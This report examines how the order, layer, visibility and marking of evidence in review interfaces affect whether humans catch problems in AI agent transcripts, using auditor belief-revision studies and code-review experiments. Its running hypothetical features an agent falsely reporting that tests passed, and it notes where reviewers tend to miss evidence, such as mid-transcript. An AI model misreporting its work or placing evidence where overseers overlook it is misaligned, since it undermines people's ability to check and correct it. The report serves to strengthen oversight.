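# How the placement of evidence in review interfaces shapes human oversight of AI outputs

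## What human reviewers are shown and where a problem can sit

Human oversight of AI means having people check what an AI system does and step in when something goes wrong. Some laws now require it, including Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into monitoring, which is following the system's operation and output, and intervention, which is correcting an output, halting a process or passing the case on. The people who do this work include safety evaluators reviewing a test run, programmers checking AI-written code, content moderators, and paid raters who pick the better of two answers.

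Almost all human reviewers inspect an AI system's output on a screen, the review interface, rather than observing the system directly, and then give a verdict. The interface's designer decides what comes first, what stays hidden until a click, and what is highlighted. Placement is where the evidence of a problem ends up as a result of these decisions. It may affect both noticing, which means seeing a problem and recognising it as one, and weighing, which is how much a noticed problem counts in the verdict.

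### The record and the agent's account of it

Much of the material under review now comes from AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools, for example to run a command or edit a file. The transcript is the full record of a run, with the agent's messages, any visible reasoning, its actions and their results. The action log is the part of the transcript that the software records automatically, with one entry per action. If the agent runs a command, the log contains the command and its output, regardless of what the agent later claims about them.

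The report is the agent's account of its work, written for the user and usually sent as the last message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes both layers in software agents: a trace of tool calls, results and running commentary, and a summary that many systems add when the task ends. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) similarly divided real coding sessions into two kinds of evidence. Each piece was either a paragraph of the agent's prose or a tool call joined to its result. The sentence "I ran the tests" and the log entry of a test run are both evidence about whether the tests ran, but only the log entry is independent of the agent's word. Reports also tend to leave out much of what the log contains.

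Research groups use the word "log" differently. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any record that an AI system generates, including timestamps and error codes, which is a broader category than an action log.

### Why people seldom read all of it

The most obvious reasons are the length and number of transcripts. According to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, a single transcript can have hundreds of thousands of tokens, the units of text that language models process, each about three quarters of an English word. In the case study *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks. Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages,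 and many ran past 10,000 words. At 10,000 words each, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 4,260 hours to read them all, or roughly two working years. The institute's staff read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks by hand and used programs, keyword searches and a second language model for the rest of the analysis.

Newer runs are even longer. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examine a single run in which a lead agent and its sub-agents generated almost 13 million tokens while trying to write a machine-learning paper. Reading all of it at the same speed would take about 650 hours. The lead agent delegated work to sub-agents 79 times, and they produced 89% of the text. Reading time understates the burden, because a reviewer also has to connect events that lie far apart and often needs subject expertise to see the connection. Pilditch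 and colleagues call this the human attention bottleneck.

Evaluators therefore read only a sample of the material. Dubois and colleagues advise reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others, to cover more of them. They also suggest reading a few turns on either side of a moment of interest. The US CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* recommends using AI tools to search large numbers of transcripts. Reviewers who use these tools start from whatever the tools have retrieved.

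Outside the testing institutes, people skip the record for more ordinary reasons. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work, 12 of them at the authors' own company. The developers mostly talked about reviewing the finished output. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and when they did look at its action log or reasoning, they mostly skimmed. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. Several took the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer, however, read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, and the interviewers suspect that skimming felt safe to the others because their tasks were small. These were experienced, heavy users, and people with less practice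 seem unlikely to read more.

### Five kinds of placement

Order is the position of evidence in the sequence a person reads, such as early or late in a transcript, or in the first or last file of a code change. Psychologists call it primacy when people give more weight to what they saw first, and recency when they give more weight to what they saw last. The order on the screen can differ from the order of events, as when an interface opens with the report, which the agent wrote last.

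Layer describes whether evidence appears in the report or only in the transcript. Visibility describes how much effort it takes to see the evidence, which may be in view when the page loads or may require a click, opening a collapsed panel or a long scroll. Designers have to trade one kind of visibility against another. A full list of steps overwhelms the reader, but *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) points out that a summary of the steps can hide an error in how the agent carried them out.

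Marking covers highlights, warning labels and anything else that singles out a passage. The last kind, side, applies only when a reviewer compares two outputs, shown either left and right or first and second. The reviewer's choice becomes a preference label. Developers train a reward model on many such labels to score answers, then use the scores to train another model. A habit of favouring the left-hand answer could therefore affect both models.

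In practice, these aspects of placement change together. Removing a warning from the report and leaving it only at step 140 of the transcript changes its layer, its order and probably its visibility. A study that compares only those two versions can show that placement mattered, but not which aspect mattered.

### One false claim in three places

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to fix a fault in its billing software. The agent works for 280 steps and ends its report by claiming that all tests passed. In fact, no tests ran, because the agent gave the test command only once, from the wrong folder. The evidence is the "no tests found" message in the output of that command.

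In the first version, the agent pastes the reply into its report, two paragraphs above the claim it contradicts. In the second, the reply appears only in the transcript, as the result of step 3. In the third, it appears only as the result of step 140. The code is the same and the claim is false in all three, so a reviewer with unlimited time and patience should reach the same verdict each time.

In the first version, the contradiction is in the report the reviewer reads. In the second, she has to open the transcript, where the contradiction is at step 3. In the third, it is at step 140, the exact middle of the run, so a reviewer who samples only the start and end of the transcript will miss it. Searching for the word "test" would find the line in either transcript, but only if the interface has a search box and the reviewer thinks the claim needs checking. A developer who takes passing tests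 as proof has no reason to check.

Moving the line also slightly changes what it proves. At step 3, a test program that finds no tests looks like an ordinary set-up problem that an agent would notice and fix. It becomes proof of a false claim only once the reviewer has confirmed that none of the following 277 steps contains a proper test run. Experimenters who move an error have to watch for this, because reviewers who dismiss the early version may be reasoning well.

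If the agent had never run a test command, the evidence would be the absence of that command. No interface can highlight a missing line, but it could show that the number of test runs was zero.

### From display to verdict

The reviewer will reject the agent's work because of the false claim only if the evidence is on her screen and she looks at it, recognises it as a problem, judges the problem serious, and acts on that judgement.

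Researchers in several fields have divided the problem in similar ways. W. W. Norton's *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* sets out the psychologist David Funder's model, in which judging someone's personality accurately requires four things. The person must do something relevant, and the judge must be in a position to see it, notice it and interpret it correctly. Gaube and colleagues list availability, detection and interpretation of information as preconditions for monitoring, and add that the overseer must then be able to intervene. In radiology, according to the review *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, Kundel and colleagues used eye tracking to sort missed findings into three types. In a search error, the reader's eyes never land on the finding. In a recognition error, they rest there briefly and move on. In a decision error, the reader looks at the finding for a long time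 or repeatedly but still does not report it. A verdict of "normal" does not show which of these errors occurred, and neither does a reviewer's click on "approve".

The chance of a correct verdict is the product of the chances at each stage, where each figure is the share of reviewers who pass that stage among those who passed the one before. With invented numbers for the billing case, in the order on screen, looked at, recognised, weighed as serious, acted on:

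- Evidence in the report: 1.00 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.24
- Evidence at step 3: 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.19
- Evidence at step 140: 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.14

The first three factors put the share of reviewers who notice the problem at 60%, 30% and 20%, with the report well ahead. But the report does badly on weighing in this made-up case. An agent that pastes the awkward line into its report seems to have been open about it, so half of those who notice attribute the claim to careless wording. Reviewers who find the same line at step 140 feel that they have caught the agent hiding something. As a result, the report's threefold advantage in noticing shrinks to less than twofold in the verdict.

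Marking a step can also help or hinder reviewers. A highlight on step 140 would draw nearly everyone's eyes to it. The same highlight on a harmless step 90 might persuade some reviewers that they have seen everything important, so fewer would scroll on to step 140. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* uses the term "early quitting" for this mechanism.

The multiplication also shows where an improvement would help more. Training every reviewer to recognise the line at step 140 would raise the last product from 0.14 to 0.18, while putting the line on every reviewer's screen would instead roughly double it, to 0.29. The Norton chapter makes a related criticism of its own field, where efforts to improve accuracy have traditionally tried to make judges reason better, which addresses one of the four hurdles.

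### Counting catches, misses and false alarms

Nobody knows for certain how many problems ordinary AI output contains, so experimenters plant known errors in the material. Sun and colleagues, whose benchmark tests AI monitors rather than people, changed how working software behaved while making sure it still passed its existing tests. For each change, they wrote a new test that passed on the original code and failed on the changed version, which confirmed that the error was real.

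The detection rate is the share of reviewers who catch a given planted error. It can mislead on its own, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Studies therefore also need to include material without errors and count false alarms, where a reviewer reports a problem that isn't there. The table continues the billing example with 100 imaginary reviewers in each group.

| Version | Flagged the test claim | Did not flag it | Share who flagged | Odds of flagging |
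|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the report | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60/40 = 1.5 |
| Evidence only at step 140 | 20 | 80 | 20% | 20/80 = 0.25 |
| Tests really ran and passed | 5 | 95 | 5% (false alarms) | 5/95 ≈ 0.05 |

The odds of flagging are the number of people who flagged divided by the number who did not. The odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, here 1.5 / 0.25 = 6. A ratio of 1 means the odds are equal, above 1 means they are higher in the first group, and below 1 means they are lower. Swapping the two groups turns 6 into 1/6.

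The odds ratio is 6, but reviewers were only three times as likely to catch the error, 60% against 20%. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities when the outcome is rare, but the two differ more as the outcome becomes common. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, warns in its training slides (2022) that people often misread odds ratios for this reason. Researchers use them partly because logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them. Odds ratios also have a convenient symmetry. The odds ratio for missing the error is 1/6, the inverse of the ratio for catching it, whereas the ratio of miss rates, 40% to 80%, is 1/2 rather than 1/3.

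An odds ratio does not show the starting detection rate. An odds ratio of 6 could mean a rise from 20% to 60%, or from 1% to just under 6%. In the second case, about 94 of every 100 reviewers still approve the billing software.

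## The theory of evidence order and its tests on auditors

Auditors check a company's accounts by collecting evidence piece by piece, some of it reassuring and some of it worrying, and then give a formal opinion that investors and lenders rely on. That opinion may depend partly on the order in which they happen to read the evidence, and accounting researchers have tested for this since the late 1980s. They have mostly worked from the belief-adjustment model, which the decision researchers Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out in *Order effects in belief updating* (1992).

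The model describes how an item of evidence affects a person's belief once they have taken it in. An older theory, about attention, bears more closely on whether they notice the item. The two theories make opposite predictions for a problem near the end of a long transcript.

### How the model updates a belief

Someone holds a belief in a claim, such as "this company will survive the year", with a strength between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Each new item of evidence pulls the belief up or down from where it stands, and the result becomes the starting point for the next item. Guiral Contreras and Esteo Sánchez (2005), in *El modelo de revisión de creencias como aproximación psicológica a la formación*, give a formula that splits into two cases:

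- Unfavourable item: Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + α × Sₖ₋₁ × s(xₖ), where s(xₖ) is negative
- Favourable item: Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + β × (1 − Sₖ₋₁) × s(xₖ), where s(xₖ) is positive

Sₖ₋₁ is the belief before the item and Sₖ is the belief after it. The term s(xₖ) is the strength the person assigns to the item, between −1 and 1. α is the person's sensitivity to unfavourable evidence, and β is their sensitivity to favourable evidence. Both range from 0 (the person ignores that kind of evidence) to 1 (the person reacts to it fully). Farmer's *Accumulating Evidence Based on Estimation Theory and Human Psychology* uses the same rule but subtracts a reference point, R, from each item's strength. R is zero when the claim is simply true or false.

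Unfavourable evidence lowers a high belief more than a low one because the first formula multiplies the evidence's strength by the current belief. With full sensitivity, an unfavourable item of strength 0.5 lowers a belief of 0.9 by 0.45, but a belief of 0.2 by only 0.1. Favourable evidence removes a fraction of the remaining doubt, so it raises a low belief more than a high one. In *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues hypothesise that the larger the anchor, meaning the belief held so far, the greater the impact of the same disconfirming item. This is usually called the contrast effect.

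For example, a reviewer might start out undecided, at 0.5, about whether an agent's bug fix works. She will read a passing test, which favours the fix, and an error message, which counts against it. Each item has a strength of 0.5, and she is fully sensitive to both.

- Error message last: 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75, then 0.75 − (0.75 × 0.5) = 0.375
- Error message first: 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.25, then 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.5) = 0.625

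She reads the same two items in both cases, but she ends up doubting the fix in one and leaning towards it in the other. The later item influences her more each time, which is called a recency effect.

Let a be the unfavourable item's strength, ignoring its sign, times α, and let b be the favourable item's strength times β. Starting from belief S, the reviewer ends at S(1 − a)(1 − b) + b(1 − a) if the unfavourable item comes last and at S(1 − a)(1 − b) + b if it comes first. The gap is therefore a × b, here 0.25, whatever the starting belief. Someone who ignores one kind of evidence shows no order effect, because a or b is then zero. Recency in this version of the model also requires mixed evidence, since two unfavourable items, for example, multiply the belief by (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) in either order.

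All of this assumes that the person updates after every item, which researchers can enforce by asking for a judgement each time (the step-by-step mode). In the end-of-sequence mode, researchers ask only once, after the last item. The person can then combine all the evidence and make a single adjustment, so the passing test and the error message would cancel out and the belief would stay at 0.5 in either order. But this requires keeping all the evidence in mind at once. Hogarth and Einhorn assumed that when this becomes too demanding, people update item by item even in this mode.

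### When the model predicts recency or primacy

*The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting* (Pietsch and Messier, 2017) sets out the predictions for mixed evidence according to how long the series is, how complex the items are and when the judgement is made.

| Mixed evidence | Judged after each item | Judged once at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short series, simple items | Recency | Primacy |
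| Short series, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Long series | Push towards primacy | Push towards primacy |

Complexity here depends on how much information each item contains and how unfamiliar the person is with the task, so the same series can be simple for an expert and complex for a student.

The bottom row needs an extra assumption. Farmer quotes Hogarth and Einhorn as expecting that α and β "would decline in a long series of evidence items" as people become committed to their beliefs. Each new item is also a smaller share of everything the person has read. The bug-fix example shows how much decline would reverse the effect. Suppose the reviewer reacts to the first item with full sensitivity and to the second with a fraction d of it. She ends at 0.75 × (1 − 0.5d) with the error message last, and at 0.25 + 0.375d with the error message first. At d = 2/3, both orders end at 0.5.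 At d = 1/2, they end at 0.56 and 0.44 respectively, so the first item has more influence.

The model can produce recency, primacy or no order effect, depending on how fast sensitivity falls. That makes a null result hard to interpret, since it may mean that order has no influence or that two influences have cancelled out. Pietsch and Messier report that in 1959 the psychologist Norman Anderson found a crossing point partway through a long series, where the order effect disappeared before recency turned into primacy.

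One later result doesn't fit the version with R at zero. Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993), in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, found that recency grew with the gap in value between two items, even when both pointed the same way. Training people to understand the task and assess the evidence better did not remove the recency. Recency may grow this way because people compare each item with their current belief rather than with zero. A mildly good item would then be disappointing after a very good one. Likewise, a reviewer who finds two faults would form a worse overall impression if the serious one came second.

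### The attention account

Anderson had a simpler explanation of primacy, which was that people tire as they work through a series and pay less attention to later items. Much of the early evidence came from lists of adjectives. *Number averaging behavior* describes a typical experiment, in which the experimenter reads out several sets of six or eight adjectives about a person and asks for a rating after each set. The rating is usually more favourable when the desirable adjectives come first. The same happened with food words, which suggests the effect has little to do with judging personality in particular.

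If fading attention causes primacy, keeping people attentive should remove it. Pietsch and Messier cite several experiments in which it did, and in some of them primacy turned into recency. Not every task with a series of items produces primacy. In research on how people learn which symptoms predict a disease, *Primacy in causal strength judgments* contrasts an experiment by López and colleagues that found recency with a related one by Yates and Curley that found primacy.

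The two theories overlap, since fatigue is one reason Hogarth and Einhorn's model shifts towards primacy in a long series. Both can be written as a smaller d. But a reviewer who reads a late error message and gives it little weight differs in practice from one who overlooks it. For the second reviewer, d is zero, and she finishes at 0.75 without knowing that anything went wrong.

A late problem thus counts most if the reviewer notices it, but she is also least likely to notice it. In an invented example, every reviewer notices an early error message but only 40% notice a late one. The reviewers with the early message all finish at 0.625. In the late group, 40% finish at 0.375 and 60% at 0.75, for an average of 0.60. An experimenter who compared only the averages would see almost no effect of placement, although more than half of the late group missed the problem. If reviewers approved anything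 above 0.5, 40% of the late group would reject the output, compared with none of the early group. An experiment therefore has to record separately whether reviewers noticed the problem and how they rated it.

### Recency in auditors' beliefs

The first tests on auditors were five experiments that Ashton and Ashton published in 1988. The experiments used deliberately simple audit cases. The auditors' beliefs depended on both the order of the evidence and how it was presented. The auditors also seemed more willing to revise their beliefs than earlier research on decision-making suggested.

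To test richer cases, Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990) ran four experiments with 251 experienced auditors, reported in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*. The evidence was all favourable in the first experiment and all unfavourable in the second, and order made no significant difference in either, as the model predicts. The other two experiments used mixed evidence. With two items, recency appeared when auditors gave a judgement after each item, but not when they judged once at the end. With four items, it appeared in both conditions. This is roughly what one would expect if auditors can weigh two items together but update one by one when there are four.

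Several later studies used the same four-item design. Jensen, Lew and Chan (1996), in *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*, gave 57 auditors a questionnaire about a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors out of its accounts. Each auditor read two favourable items followed by two unfavourable ones, or the reverse. After each item, the auditors restated how strongly they believed that the controls would prevent material errors (those large enough to matter). The second pair of items influenced their beliefs more than the first.

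Guiral Contreras and Esteo Sánchez sent a going-concern case to 575 randomly chosen Spanish auditors and got 81 usable replies. A going-concern judgement is an assessment of whether a company will be able to stay in business. The fictional company in the case sold beer and was making heavy losses, and the auditors learned that outside experts put its chance of continuing at 45%. The auditors then read two reassuring and two worrying items, each on its own sheet, and estimated the chance again after every sheet. The table shows the average estimates in per cent.

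| Order | Experts' figure | After item 1 | After item 2 | After item 3 | After item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring items first (42 auditors) | 45 | 49.4 | 51.2 | 33.5 | 28.7 |
| Worrying items first (39 auditors) | 45 | 36.9 | 27.4 | 43.6 | 51.2 |

The two groups finished 22.5 points apart after reading the same four sheets. The study's headline figures make the gap look larger, with a fall of 20.7 points in one group and a rise of 14.2 in the other. Those figures measure change from the estimate made after the first sheet, so they leave out that sheet's effect.

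Most of the gap comes from the reassuring pair, which raised the estimate by only 6.2 points when it came first but by 23.8 when it came last. The worrying pair lowered it by 17.6 points when it came first and by 22.5 when it came last. Some of this may be an artefact, because the 45% was the experts' opinion. An auditor who privately thought the company's chances were worse would have needed some reassuring evidence just to reach 49%.

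Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016), in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment*, avoided this difficulty by asking auditors for their own starting estimate. They recruited experienced auditors from a large firm in Germany and based the case on a real audit of a company in financial trouble. In the first experiment, 161 auditors read four items of evidence and gave an estimate after each. Those who read the favourable items last raised their estimate by 8.4 points on average, while those who read the unfavourable items last lowered theirs by 4.0, an order effect of 12.4 points.

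The second experiment was closer to how a reviewer works. Another 92 auditors read eight longer items, averaging about 73 words each, and judged once at the end. The order effect was almost as large, at 11.7 points. The estimate rose by only 0.8 points when the favourable items came last and fell by 10.9 when the unfavourable items did. Asking for a single judgement at the end gave these auditors little or no protection against the order effect.

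None of these series was long compared with a transcript. *Order effects in auditors' internal control judgments* (Morton, 1993) compared a shorter series with a longer one, using 85 experienced auditors and 50 students. Morton's theory was that people who are confident in a belief defend it, which produces primacy, while less confident people are open to contrasting evidence. The students behaved as she predicted, but the auditors did not, showing recency where order affected them at all. Pietsch and Messier cite studies of amateur investors that also found recency in long series, possibly because the items were too simple to tire anyone. Research on accounting and investment has given little support to the prediction that long series push judgments towards primacy.

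### Beliefs and verdicts

An auditor's belief affects other people only through the audit report. Guiral Contreras and Esteo Sánchez therefore also asked what report each auditor would issue: a clean one, a qualified one stating a reservation, or a refusal to give an opinion.

Among the auditors who read the worrying items last, 36 of 42 chose a qualified report, 5 refused an opinion and 1 gave a clean report. Among those who read them first, 34 of 39 chose a qualified report, 1 refused an opinion and 4 gave a clean report. Reports were somewhat harsher, by a statistically significant margin, when the worrying items came last (p = 0.036). But about 86% of auditors in both groups chose the middle option, a qualified report, even though the groups' average estimates were more than 20 points apart. Order made a larger difference to the reports of the 104 postgraduate students who took the same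 test. Of those who read the worrying items last, 12 of 42 refused an opinion, compared with 5 of 62 who read them first.

Earlier going-concern studies, which Guiral Contreras and Esteo Sánchez review, had mixed results on this last step. Asare (1992) found that auditors who read the negative evidence last were more likely to issue a qualified report. Messier (1992) found a recency effect in the estimates of survival but not in the stated probability of qualifying the report.

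When a verdict has only a few options, a person's belief can shift a lot without changing the verdict, provided it doesn't cross the threshold between two options. The same should be true of a reviewer who can only approve or reject. The order of evidence would then affect decisions most in borderline cases, and an experiment that uses an obvious failure could miss the effect.

### Auditors who showed no recency

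In *An examination of order effects in auditors' inherent risk assessments*, Monroe and Ng (2000) gave 70 auditors a case study and found no effect of order. The task was to judge inherent risk, which is how prone an account is to serious error before anyone considers the company's controls. Monroe and Ng suggest that the auditors leaned towards caution. An auditor who rates the risk too low may plan too little checking, which can have serious consequences, whereas a rating that is too high mostly means extra work. An auditor who assumes the worst gives little weight to reassuring evidence, wherever it appears in the sequence. In the model's terms, β is then close to zero, and so is the order effect a × b.

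This matters for AI oversight because safety evaluators may have similar incentives. A reviewer who expects blame for a missed problem but not for a false alarm might not be affected much by recency. A programmer who wants to finish and merge the code has different incentives.

Anderson and Maletta reported primacy, the opposite of recency, in a 1999 article on the role of risk in auditors' belief revision. The attention account gives a reason to expect a link between primacy and risk, since people read less carefully where they expect no trouble. There is some independent evidence that auditors do this. Pietsch and Messier describe an experiment by Coram and colleagues (2004) in which auditors under time pressure appeared to skip some of the sample items they were supposed to test, but only when the risk of error was low.

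Kennedy (1993) also found no recency among auditors in a going-concern task with a single judgement at the end, although MBA students given the same task did show it. Her eight items averaged only 13 words each. Koch and colleagues cite this to explain why their own auditors, who had items more than five times as long and an extensive background story, did show recency. Other differences between the two studies could be responsible, but the model predicts this pattern. Transcript steps are usually closer to the long items than to the short ones.

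### Experience, effort and scepticism

The evidence is mixed on whether experience protects reviewers from order effects. Messier and Tubbs (1994), in *Recency effects in belief revision*, found that audit experience reduced recency, but Jensen and colleagues found no such reduction among their 57 auditors. In the Spanish study, final estimates were 32 points apart for students and 22 for auditors, but experience was not a statistically significant factor. Of the several background variables Koch and colleagues tested in their first experiment, only experience in the client's industry, steel, made a difference.

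Messier and Tubbs also studied auditors reviewing a subordinate's judgement that recency had already distorted. They expected experience to matter here too, but found only weak support for this. A second review may therefore not correct the distortion, which is relevant to anyone who checks a summary instead of the evidence behind it.

Extra effort has reduced recency more consistently than experience has. Kennedy told some of her participants that a committee would examine their answers and might ask them to justify each one. This reduced recency among the students; the auditors had shown none to begin with. Cushing and Ahlawat (1996) required half of their auditors to write a memo explaining their decision. Recency was strong among the auditors who wrote no memo and not significant among those who did. In *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005), Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington reviewed the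 accounting studies that used the model. Pietsch and Messier report that the three concluded that recency in short series has more to do with effort than with experience.

Scepticism may also help, but the evidence is thin. Koch and colleagues gave their auditors a 30-question personality scale and focused on the traits that concern evidence: a questioning mind, a willingness to suspend judgement and a desire to find out more. In the first experiment, the order effect was 16.5 points among auditors who scored low on these traits and 7.6 among those who scored high. The sceptical group still showed recency, the difference between the groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.087), and the test using the full scale was not significant. In the second experiment, sceptical auditors reported concentrating harder, and greater effort was associated with less recency, though this association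 was also only marginally significant (p = 0.092).

*The Influence of Audit Evidence Framing on Auditors' Judgment* (Vinson, Pike and colleagues, 2024) combines the belief-adjustment model with attribute framing, which means describing the same fact in positive or negative terms.

### Time pressure

Most people who review AI output have more of it than they can read, so it would be useful to know how time pressure changes order effects. Pietsch and Messier surveyed the field in 2017 and found no research on this question in auditors' judgements. They predicted that a little pressure would make people concentrate and so reduce recency. Heavy pressure should push people back into item-by-item updating, which means more recency in a short series and more primacy in a long one. Under extreme pressure, people may ignore part of the evidence or choose more or less at random.

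The existing experiments on hurried auditors mostly concern what the auditors overlook. In a study by Braun (2000), which Pietsch and Messier summarise, auditors under time pressure concentrated on the number and size of errors. They paid less attention to features of the errors that might have pointed to fraud, even though they had all the evidence in front of them. A hurried transcript reviewer might likewise confirm that the tests passed but miss that the agent had edited them.

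Time pressure may also change how much weight people give to bad news, but the findings conflict. In an experiment with amateur investors, Pietsch and Messier found that those under more time pressure gave lower estimates of a share price, apparently because they gave more weight to the negative news. Other researchers found that people choosing candidates for a university programme gave more weight to positive information when under time pressure.

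People in a hurry also may not stay close to their first impression. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Rebholz, Seida and Papenmeier tested the prediction that if people start from a given number and adjust away from it, having less time should leave their estimates closer to that number. Four studies with 898 participants did not confirm this. The studies used arbitrary numbers rather than a series of evidence, so they don't contradict the auditor experiments, but they cast doubt on the idea that a belief moves step by step until time runs out.

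### Auditors received every item

Hardly any of these experiments tested whether auditors could find a problem. The researchers chose a few relevant items and showed auditors each of them and nothing else. Koch and colleagues first tested their items on 13 auditors to check that people read them as intended. In the main experiments, auditors mistook a favourable item for an unfavourable one, or the reverse, less than 2% of the time. The design ensured that auditors noticed almost every item, and Koch and colleagues list the lack of any information search as an important limitation of their study.

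A transcript reviewer has to find the relevant items before weighing them. The relevant error message may be one line among hundreds of steps, most of which aren't evidence for or against the agent's honesty or competence. In the belief-adjustment model, steps of zero strength don't change the reader's belief, however many there are, but in the attention account each one uses up some of the reader's concentration. The auditor results therefore can't be used to predict how often reviewers will detect a problem at step 3 or step 140. Code review experiments, in which people have to find a planted error, are much better suited to that.

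The results apply best to a reviewer who no longer has to search for evidence. Someone who opens eight passages retrieved by a search tool, reads them in the order shown and then gives one verdict is doing nearly the same task as the 92 auditors in Koch and colleagues' second experiment. If the passages are complex and conflict with each other, a reasonable first guess is an order effect of around 10 points on a 100-point scale. If all of them are damning, the model predicts no order effect.

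The model also applies to interfaces that open with the agent's report. Suppose that a confident report raises the reviewer's belief from 0.5 to 0.75 before she reaches the error message. The message then lowers her belief by 0.375, compared with 0.25 if she had never read the report. She may well feel more let down, but her belief ends at 0.375 instead of 0.25, so the agent still benefits from having written a confident report. This assumes that she goes on to read the transcript and notices the message, and a reassuring report may make both less likely.

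A designer might keep reviewers alert by asking for a suspicion score after every step. That would recreate the step-by-step condition, in which auditors showed recency even with only two items. It would also make reviewers attend to each step, and similar measures in the adjective experiments removed primacy or turned it into recency. The trade could still be worth making for a long transcript where the main danger is that nobody sees step 140, because a reviewer can correct for an overweighted step by rereading it, but not for one she never saw. Requiring her to explain her verdict, like the memo in Cushing and Ahlawat's experiment, could then reduce some of the recency from the scores.

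## Experiments that move an error or change its size

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether an error's position affects whether reviewers notice it. They moved planted errors to different places in a code review, in which programmers read a colleague's changes before those changes are added to the shared code. Unlike the auditors, these reviewers had to find the problem themselves.

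### Swapping the first and last files

Tools such as GitHub list changed files alphabetically, so a file's name largely determines when a reviewer reaches it. Fregnan and colleagues wrote a Java code change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each, and planted one defect in each of two files. One group of reviewers saw one of the defective files first and the other last, and a second group saw them the other way round. The researchers renamed the files to keep both lists alphabetical and made sure that the first and last files had no links to each other.

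The corner-case defect was in a function that calculates discounts. According to the comment above the function, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code gave the discount only to levels above 2, so customers at level 2 paid full price. The missing-break defect was in a function that sets shipping costs by country. In a Java switch statement, the program continues from one case to the next unless it reaches a "break" instruction. The UK case had no break, so the program continued into the default case and doubled the UK cost.

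Of the 372 people who opened the online experiment, 106 finished it and passed a basic check, which removed anyone who had left no remarks and spent under ten minutes. Of those 106, 72 were software developers. The researchers told participants to review as they normally would, and participants did not know about the defects. A defect counted as found only if the reviewer left a remark near it that clearly described the problem.

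| Defect | Found when first | Found when last | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 2.75 |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 1.44 |

Dividing the odds in first place by the odds in last place gives (34/22)/(18/32) = 2.75 for the corner-case defect and (26/24)/(24/32) = 1.44 for the missing-break defect.

Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the corner-case defect were 64% lower when it was in last place. This is the inverse of the 2.75 odds ratio, since 1/2.75 = 0.36. Their regression model, which also accounts for experience, review time and interruptions, gives a similar reduction of about 62%.

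The chance of finding the corner-case defect fell from 61% to 36%, a relative drop of 41%, which is smaller than the drop in the odds. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) misreports the result, saying that bugs in the first file were "64% more likely" to be detected. By the original counts, reviewers were 69% more likely to find the corner-case defect when it came first, and 21% more likely to find the missing-break defect. The 64% figure is close for the first defect only by coincidence, and is far too high for the second.

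### Did position matter for only one defect?

The corner-case result was statistically significant (p = 0.011), but the missing-break result was not (p = 0.346). Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the two defects demand different amounts of effort. To find the corner-case defect, a reviewer has to read the comment, understand the code and see that they disagree. One participant who missed it said, "I didn't read the JavaDoc carefully enough", meaning the comment. The missing break has a recognisable form. One participant who found it habitually checked for break statements after forgetting them in the past.

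This is plausible and would matter for transcripts. A red error message also has a recognisable shape, but the "no tests found" line in the billing example is a serious problem only because the agent claimed that all tests passed. Late placement might therefore reduce detection of false claims more than detection of crashes.

However, the experiment is too small to show that position affected the two defects differently. Rough 95% confidence intervals for the odds ratios, calculated from the counts, are 1.2 to 6.0 for the corner-case defect and 0.7 to 3.1 for the missing break. They overlap so much that the effect could be the same for both. Testing for a difference would take many more reviewers or several defects of each type.

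The experiment also did not test the middle of a review. Each defect was always at one end of a change of roughly 250 lines, so the result is relevant to comparing step 3 with step 280 of the billing transcript, but not to step 140. Fregnan and colleagues chose five files because they expected more people to abandon a longer review. They think a longer review may show a stronger effect. In the real code changes they also analysed, files further down the list received fewer comments.

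### Time on screen and what reviewers believed

The experiment's software recorded which files were visible at each moment. On average, the first file was on screen for 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09, a significant difference (p = 0.002). These figures don't show where people were looking, and more than one file could be partly visible at once.

Still, reviewers spent an average of six minutes on the last file, which is a long time for about 45 lines. The average reviewer evidently reached it, so many of those who missed the defect there probably opened the file but didn't recognise the defect. A few may never have scrolled that far.

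After the review, Fregnan and colleagues showed everyone the two defects and asked whether position had affected their success in finding them. About 73% said no for the corner-case defect and 76% for the missing-break defect. The researchers see a mismatch between what developers believe affects their reviews and what does.

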